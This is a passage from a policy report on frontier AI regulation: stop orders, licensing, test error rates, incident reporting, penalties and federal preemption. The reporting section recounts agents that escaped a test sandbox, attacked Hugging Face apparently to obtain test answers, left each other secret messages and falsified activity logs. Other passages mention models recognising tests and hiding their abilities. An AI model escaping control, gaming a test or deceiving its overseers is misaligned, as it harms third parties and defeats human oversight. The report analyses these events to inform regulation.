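| Approval required | The developer | Risk is low enough to accept | Set by statute, or none | The model stays unreleased | Against a refusal or a failure to decide |
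| Stop order | The regulator | Serious danger | None before the order; strict limits afterwards | The model stays in use | Against the order, usually while obeying it |

The entries are typical, but a statute can depart from them, so the label on a bill is a poor guide to how much power it gives the state. A statute could require approval but treat a model as approved if the regulator does not answer within 60 days, which would turn the licence into a waiting period. It could also let officials stop a model on slight suspicion, which would make a stop order nearly as strict as a licence.

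### What happens when the regulator is late

Suppose developers submit three models a month and the regulator can test two. After a year, the regulator has tested 24 of the 36 models. If the law requires approval before release, the other 12 are still waiting, and a newly submitted model will wait six months to be tested. If the law instead lets developers release a model once a deadline has passed, no queue builds up, but a third of the models are released untested.

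OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules takes the second approach. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. The blueprint therefore amounts to a waiting period followed by notice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a check works only as well as CAISI's capacity allows, which is currently small.

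American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Congress changed the default in 1962, and companies have needed the FDA's approval since then.

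The episode is a good argument against letting a missed deadline count as permission for the most dangerous products, because the outcome depended on one stubborn official. But if a licence had no deadline, a regulator could block a model by doing nothing. One compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if a model had failed a test or the developer had withheld information. The developer could then ask a court to order a decision.

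### How the federal proposals compare

| Proposal | Before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Model must meet government standards, mostly after 18 months | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer publishes a report | Commerce Secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
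| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation without binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests the model, or the deadline passes | Nobody |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three main bills that would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing, so a shortage of verifiers could delay releases even if the regulator worked quickly.

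The SAFE AI Act draft would have the government set binding safety standards for models and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For up to a year and a half, the Secretary could therefore stop a model without any government standards to judge it by. This is better than having no emergency power, but it leaves a lot to one official's judgment when companies would least know what to expect.

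The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, sees it as necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm". Its shutdown requirement resembles the one in SB 1047 and would make any stop order more useful. A developer can fairly easily switch off a model on its own servers, but it may have less control over copies running in a customer's data centre.

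Two other congressional efforts would control releases. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require federal testing before a model reaches the market, according to Biometric Update. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

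Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October after a leak, also uses a standard of "imminent" risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. A statute can have that effect if it makes a narrow power the only lawful way to act, thereby removing broader powers that officials already have.

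All bills now before Congress will expire when its term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so the party would need four Republicans there. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

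### How a stop order would work under the July FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a detailed procedure for stop orders. It lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of danger.

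| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congress has received a copy by now |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

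The government bears the burden of proof. At the hearing, the Secretary has to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Each 90-day renewal of a final order requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary doesn't decide within 45 days of a provisional order, the restriction ends, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

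Developers also have rights under the law that Anthropic lacked in June. The order must state what would get it lifted and describe any correction that could remove the danger. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

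The right of appeal is weaker. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar restriction under this bill could begin and end without a judge reviewing it. After a final order, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must move quickly but can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

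Some delay before judicial review is reasonable, because a judge could defeat an order's purpose by pausing it while learning what the model does. But 45 days is a long time in this industry. Letting the court review a provisional order after two weeks would still leave the government time to respond to an emergency.

The bill has another weakness in its rules on evidence. The department must apply the Secretary's methods for judging danger before making its finding, but only if the Secretary has published any. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish them. Requiring publication would fix this.

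The order would cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't get around the order by distilling the model into a new one.

#### The only lawful route

The July text makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that bypassed it. No other law could authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to this section. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act without that reference, an order from Homeland Security might be unenforceable.

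The clause is meant to prevent improvised interventions, but it covers only those that an official justifies by imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the controls on Mythos and Fable by citing possible use by foreign military intelligence. An official could give that reason again and argue that the procedure did not apply. The clause could therefore restrict officials more when they claim that a catastrophe is imminent than when they claim a lesser danger.

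It would also do little about informal pressure. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a preview, there was no order for a court to strike down. The bill might let a company challenge such a request, but a company that has decided to cooperate won't sue.

### How dangerous a model must be

The July FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" more loosely than the term implies, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could come much later.

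Suppose a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and a group using it would need nine months to finish. On the literal reading, the Secretary could act on the day of release, because the foreseeable and material risk already exists. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something, and that harm nine months away doesn't qualify. If a court agreed, the Secretary might have to wait until the group had nearly finished. Legislators could avoid this dispute by replacing "imminent" with a test of whether waiting would make the harm much harder to prevent.

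The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, praises the bill for leaving technical assessment to specialists and having the Commerce Department step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This narrow standard would protect developers from constant interference. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* is more critical, describing the measure as a visibility bill with a strong power that the government could use only against large events. A narrow standard makes sense for an order that takes effect immediately and that the developer can't challenge in court for weeks. It makes much less sense if that order is the government's only power over releases, because most chances to prevent harm come before an emergency.

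Under the bill, verifiers would instead check whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking size and probability into account. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. Most people would want more precautions before accepting a 1% chance of a disaster that size, particularly if the benefits went mainly to the developer and its customers.

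The June draft of the bill gave the government a larger role in this decision. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of the draft, CAISI would have set the acceptable level of risk with help from other agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court. Going to court first gives the developer a neutral judge from the start, but the July procedure is faster. Congress could use both, with courts deciding ordinary cases and the Secretary acting alone only in emergencies.

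### How many mistakes a test would make

A regulator with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the 95 safe ones. If the regulator stops every flagged model, it will stop 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, and let 1 dangerous model through.

The test is fairly accurate, but only about 30% of the models it stops are dangerous, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the same test would stop about twelve safe models for every dangerous one.

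The regulator can change these numbers by moving the threshold for flagging a model. A lenient threshold might catch 60% of the dangerous models and flag 3% of the safe ones, while a strict threshold might catch 95% and flag 30%. To choose between them, the regulator has to assign a cost to each kind of mistake. In the table below, holding back a safe model costs $100 million. Releasing a dangerous one has an expected cost of $8 billion if nobody can recall it, but $2 billion if the developer can withdraw it before most of the harm occurs. All of these figures are invented, and the expected costs are averages over all dangerous models, most of which might never cause a disaster.

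| Threshold | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total cost if all are closed | Total cost if all are open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | About 3 | $4.3 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Middle | 1 | 9 or 10 | $3.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Strict | 0.25 | 28 or 29 | $3.4 billion | $4.9 billion |

For closed models, the middle threshold works best. The strict threshold prevents another 0.75 dangerous releases but holds back 19 more safe models, which isn't worth it if developers can recall dangerous models after release. For open-weight models, the strict threshold is best by a wide margin because each dangerous release does four times as much harm.

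A real regulator wouldn't know most of these numbers. Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, and if models recognise the test, it may catch far fewer than 80%. But the calculation shows which facts matter, and two of its conclusions don't depend on the exact figures.

Milder restrictions justify a stricter threshold. If the regulator could limit a flagged model's riskiest abilities to vetted users instead of blocking the model, a false alarm might cost $20 million instead of $100 million. The strict threshold would then be cheapest for closed models as well, at about $1.1 billion compared with $2.2 billion for the middle one. The July FRONTIER Act allows this, because the Secretary could restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access.

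A second test can also remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the regulator used the middle threshold, then gave the 13 or 14 flagged models a slower test that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and cleared 80% of the safe ones. On average, it would stop 3.8 dangerous models and only 1.9 safe ones. This works well only if the two tests misclassify different models. A model that hid its abilities in the quick test would never reach the slow one.

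### Why publishing weights changes the balance

A stop order under the July FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not unrelated people who had already downloaded the weights. For open-weight models, the government therefore needs either a waiting period before release or a licence requirement.

It would be sensible to regulate closed and open-weight releases differently. For a closed model, a short waiting period backed by stop orders would usually be enough, because officials could correct a mistake later. To release the weights of a model above a high capability threshold, a developer should need approval and should have to show that the model stays safe after determined attempts to remove its safeguards. The White House's testing framework does roughly the opposite, since it leaves out open-weight models for now.

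To limit the burden on open developers, the law could exempt any model that is no more dangerous than weights already available for download, because blocking such a model gains very little. Blocking a slightly more dangerous model protects the public only until someone in another country publishes a similar one, but a delay of several months could still give defenders time to patch software or prepare treatments.

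### The comparison with drug approval

People who want licences for AI often point to the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as minimum requirements for experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. They see several reasons why simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly.

The regulator first has to define the product it is approving. This is harder for a model than for a drug, which is a particular molecule at a particular dose that the company can't quietly change after approval. A model's behavior depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software, and developers update the model every few weeks. Approving the weights alone would miss many of these changes, but requiring approval for every update would be unworkable.

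Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about AI's harms. Researchers can estimate how often a drug causes liver damage by giving it to thousands of patients, but no trial can measure how often a model contributes to a catastrophe, because nobody can assign probabilities to the possible harms with much confidence. Some models, unlike drugs, can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better.

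An AI model can also help one user harm thousands of people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a bad drug mainly injures the people who take it. This difference makes approval harder to design, since the regulator can't just study users. But it also strengthens the case for some control before release, because a warning label doesn't protect people who never use the model.

The last difficulty is that several companies may share responsibility for a dangerous AI system. A drug company controls most of what matters about its product, but one company may develop an AI model, another fine-tune it and a third give it tools. A licence for the developer covers only the first of these steps.

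Other features of drug regulation carry over to AI much better. The most valuable is probably that companies must produce good evidence before they can sell, which gives them a reason to pay for better tests. Without an approval requirement, a developer that tests thoroughly risks finding a problem its competitors never looked for. Drug trials also expand in stages, from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients, much as a developer might give a model to vetted customers before everyone else.

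A company that wants to test a drug on people applies to the FDA and can usually start after 30 days unless the agency objects, but it needs the FDA's approval before it sells the drug. AI regulators could do the same, with a waiting period for limited releases and required approval for releases that can't be reversed.

Speed is the feature of drug approval least suited to AI. The FDA generally aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model under review. Carpenter and Ezell think better evaluations and lessons from other forms of AI regulation could help overcome some of the problems they describe. That suggests requiring approval for a few high-risk releases at first, and extending the requirement only if the tests prove informative.

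### Capture, political abuse and slow review

Large developers can still influence the standard if small ones are exempted from a licence. They know the regulator's officials and can argue for tests that suit their own models. In September 2026, ARI and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to make sure that the government, "not AI companies", sets binding standards.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for. American stockbrokers already fund a similar body, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. An AI standards body could update its tests without waiting for Congress, but like a private auditor, it would depend on a handful of developers for its income. This arrangement would be safer if the funding came from a compulsory levy, a government agency could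 reject or tighten the standards, and people from outside the industry held most of the board seats. The body should also not be able to approve releases by itself.

Political abuse of the power to block releases is a more serious worry. The July FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the new Under Secretary for AI Security as the officer who makes the rules and oversees the verifiers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, the person who knew most about the model, but could block its release without that official's agreement.

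The Trump administration restricted models in 2026 without any such statute, so this danger exists whether or not Congress legislates. Written findings, reports to Congress and a court that can overturn an order would make abuse harder than it is now. The July bill provides all three but requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, not provisional ones. A government could therefore restrict a model for six weeks without telling the public why. It should have to publish at least the name of the model and the general reason within a few days.

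Slow review partly reflects officials' incentives. Officials who approve a model that later causes a disaster will face hearings and headlines, but if they delay a useful model, they will rarely hear from the people it would have helped. Deadlines counteract this caution, but only if the regulator has enough staff to meet them. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill on this point. The bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in a definition, and the fees it collects from developers are meant to cover only the cost of registering them.

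Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, and in return the FDA agrees to targets for how quickly it decides. AI developers could afford similar fees. If five developers split the $100 million annual budget of a testing body, each would pay $20 million, or 5% of the cost of a single $400 million training run. To keep the fees from giving developers influence, Congress could set them in advance and make them the same whether or not the regulator approves a model.

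## Reporting incidents, enforcing the rules and dividing authority

However strong its powers, a regulator can use them only after it learns that a model or a company's safeguards have failed. It may learn this from the company, the company's employees, outsiders or its own inspectors. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in to the government.

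### Reporting deadlines

Suppose a developer loses control of an AI agent, which breaks into an international hospital group's network and disrupts treatment, injuring two patients. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer learns that its model was responsible. Loss of control that injures someone is a "critical safety incident" under both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so the developer must report it. If the developer has signed the EU Code of Practice, it must also tell the EU's AI Office.

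| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | March 16 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 9 a.m. on March 4 |
| Both state laws, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 9 a.m. on March 2 |
| EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | March 6 |
| EU Code, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | March 3 |

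The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define that word. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, starts the count once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can respond, such as the police.

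California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may add to its report later but does not have to. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

If the agent had copied the hospitals' files without hurting anyone, the Code would still require a report within five days for a serious breach, but the state laws might not require one.

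### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents hijack Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site for weaknesses |
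| July | Agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation |
| November | California sues OpenAI |

The public learned of the May activity only in September, through a Reuters article that Claims Journal ran as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and other authorities about the July attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, although the AI Act exempts research and testing.

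SB 53 was the only American frontier law in force at the time. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or damage above $1 billion. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far smaller, so a report was mandatory only if the incident met all three conditions of the fourth kind:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
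- this happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"
- it happened in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined these conditions soon after the attack and found each open to dispute. METR and Redwood Research have since strengthened the evidence of deception, finding that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

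The second condition was probably met too, because SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Some news reports wrongly describe the law as excluding anything that happens during a safety test.

The third condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack far from a catastrophe, since it did limited damage. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these agents did both, which is a good argument for treating the incident as a sign of increased risk.

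California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the investigators published their findings on the falsified logs.

Senator Wiener believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But such behavior counted only if it increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar objection.

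### Widening the duty to report

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public knows about them mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't show that their models have never escaped.

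The definition also has a gap for theft. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the country's most capable model, SB 53 would not require a report unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Legislators amended the bill to limit several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm, according to the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois copied the resulting definition, including the gap for theft.

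Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report an event should depend on how much the government could learn from it. They would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They also want regulators to be able to ask follow-up questions, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had missed earlier warnings.

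The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never supposed to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. A narrower rule could cover any theft of a frontier model's weights and any case in which a developer's model breaks into a system it has no permission to enter. The company could send a short notice within 72 hours and the details a month later. It should also have to tell the victim, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

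OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. A spokesperson for Newsom said the law "was designed to be updated", but its yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so changing what counts as an incident would take a new act. New York's new office has more flexibility because it can make rules and must recommend changes to the law every year from 2028.

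Reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but its sharing clause does not mention the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which may contain the earliest signs of trouble. New York can share both with other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, so the public will see only yearly anonymised totals. California's are due from January 2027.

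### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem that the company does not report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and show the reports to directors and senior officers every quarter, leaving out any director or officer whom a report accuses.

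The rules on evidence favour the employee. If a company fires a safety researcher a week after the researcher writes to the attorney general, the researcher must first show that the letter more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have fired the researcher anyway. A court can block retaliation during the case and make the company pay the legal fees of a researcher who wins.

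But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices agents contacting outside servers may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but if the July attack broke no reporting rule, the engineer would have to identify another violation. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although contractors often do testing and security work. Covering everyone who works on frontier models would add little burden and make it harder for a company to keep a danger within a small group.

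CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in the RAISE Act. New York employees have to rely on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### Inspectors and outside investigators

SB 53 does not provide for inspectors. California's attorney general can demand documents under general powers, but usually needs a reason to open an investigation. The EU's AI Office can go further. It can ask a developer for documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code if necessary.

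Outside investigators who need a company's permission face different limits. METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. Their investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it was not meant to establish whether the company was at fault. A subpoena is better suited to that because the company cannot choose which weeks it covers.

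Victims and journalists also uncovered much of what the public knows. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It should treat a report from the victim of an attack as seriously as one from the developer.

### Penalties and powers

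| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; a new state office for disclosure statements | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Highest fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue | 0.005% of revenue | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 3%, or $600 million |
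| Power to test a model | None | None | Yes |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | None | None | Yes |

The leading developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. California's highest fine is only 0.2% of revenue even for a company at the $500 million threshold for "large" developers.

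A fine of at most $1 million is unlikely to change a release decision. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could raise one week's revenue by 1% by skipping a promised test, it would gain about $3.8 million. With a one-in-four chance of paying the full $1 million, its expected fine would be $250,000.

Both states started with higher penalties. According to the State Assembly, California's maximum was once $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that New York cut its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

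SB 53 also does not define what counts as a single violation. A company that ignored its safety framework for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100, so its fine could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. A court will have to decide unless legislators clarify the law. The fines in both states apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

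The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments intended mainly to delay duties for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal left the fines for model developers unchanged and would have given the AI Office more authority over products that companies build on their own models.

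#### Staff and money

Enforcement also requires staff, and in February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. If each cost the state $250,000 a year and spent half a year on the case, their work would cost $1 million, equal to the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

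New York will charge large developers the cost of running its new office, which protects the office from state budget cuts. The European Commission has reported that the AI Office employs more than 125 people, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy. California's emergency services office is gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, now works there.

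### Investigations and lawsuits so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models by early December 2026. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". But investigators have been busy, mostly with OpenAI:

- In January 2026 Bonta ordered xAI to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent, which is a serious harm but not a large-scale risk.
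- In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.
- In June a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).
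- After the July attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. City & State PA (2026) reports that they also asked it to preserve its records.
- In late September the press reported a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

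California has gone furthest. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November, and the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers acts that harm a whole community.

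The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its tests while running dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In its complaint, the state rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

These are allegations, and the nuisance claim may be difficult to prove. The agents mainly attacked one company, so the state will have to show that OpenAI's conduct threatened the wider public. But under these older laws, unlike SB 53, a court could order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. That could matter much more than the money. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, so a large penalty would require a court to count many violations.

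### Federal preemption of state laws

States have done much of this work because Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Congress could stop them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order could not cancel SB 53 by itself, since the president cannot repeal a state law. The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested using its own authority against state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney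 General's Office. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

The bills in Congress have since moved away from this approach:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Override for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower override, aimed at the states' frontier rules |
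| FRONTIER Act, revised in November 2026 | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Stronger state laws stay in force |

A federal rule's effect on state law depends on whether it is a ceiling or a floor. If Congress gave developers five days to report an incident and made that a ceiling, New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline. If the five days were a floor, developers would still have to meet New York's deadline, and California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter in practice.

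#### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, but from 2027 a company could have to report one incident to several state offices on different schedules. A single federal report would save the company work when it most needs its staff to contain the problem.

Expertise is a stronger reason to give authority to the federal government rather than the states. Arnold and Llerena, who want much more reporting, accept that states often lack the resources and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. A state emergency office cannot easily judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen reveals classified knowledge. Some critics of SB 1047 still prefer federal regulation. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Mission Local that it would be better, and he does not regret opposing the bill.

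#### The case for state experiments

CSIS describes the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law. States have tried shutdown requirements, audits and several kinds of threshold, and the more demanding versions have mostly failed to pass. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also think California's experience can inform federal policy, but they want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

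The July attack partly supports this argument because it showed, within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, that the reporting rule was too narrow, which is the kind of flaw an experiment should reveal. But the three states with frontier laws define an incident the same way, so three laws would have revealed no more than one. Their similarity also weakens the complaint about a patchwork, because a company that complies with one of these laws has done most of the work of complying with the others.

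State law lets California and New York avoid duplicate reports by recognising a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's rule too, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. A developer that broke the federal rule would also break state law, so the state could act even if federal officials did not. California is stricter with its own cities and counties, and SB 53 overrides any rules on catastrophic risk they have adopted since the start of 2025.

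An override is therefore easiest to justify where a federal rule already covers the same danger at least as strictly. A three-year override of state laws that began before such a rule was working would remove the few binding duties that exist while AI is advancing quickly. If Congress overrode every state law as it applies to frontier models, OpenAI could also argue that California may not sue it under the state's nuisance law, even though that law is much older than AI. A clause that covered only safety frameworks and incident reports would still allow such lawsuits.
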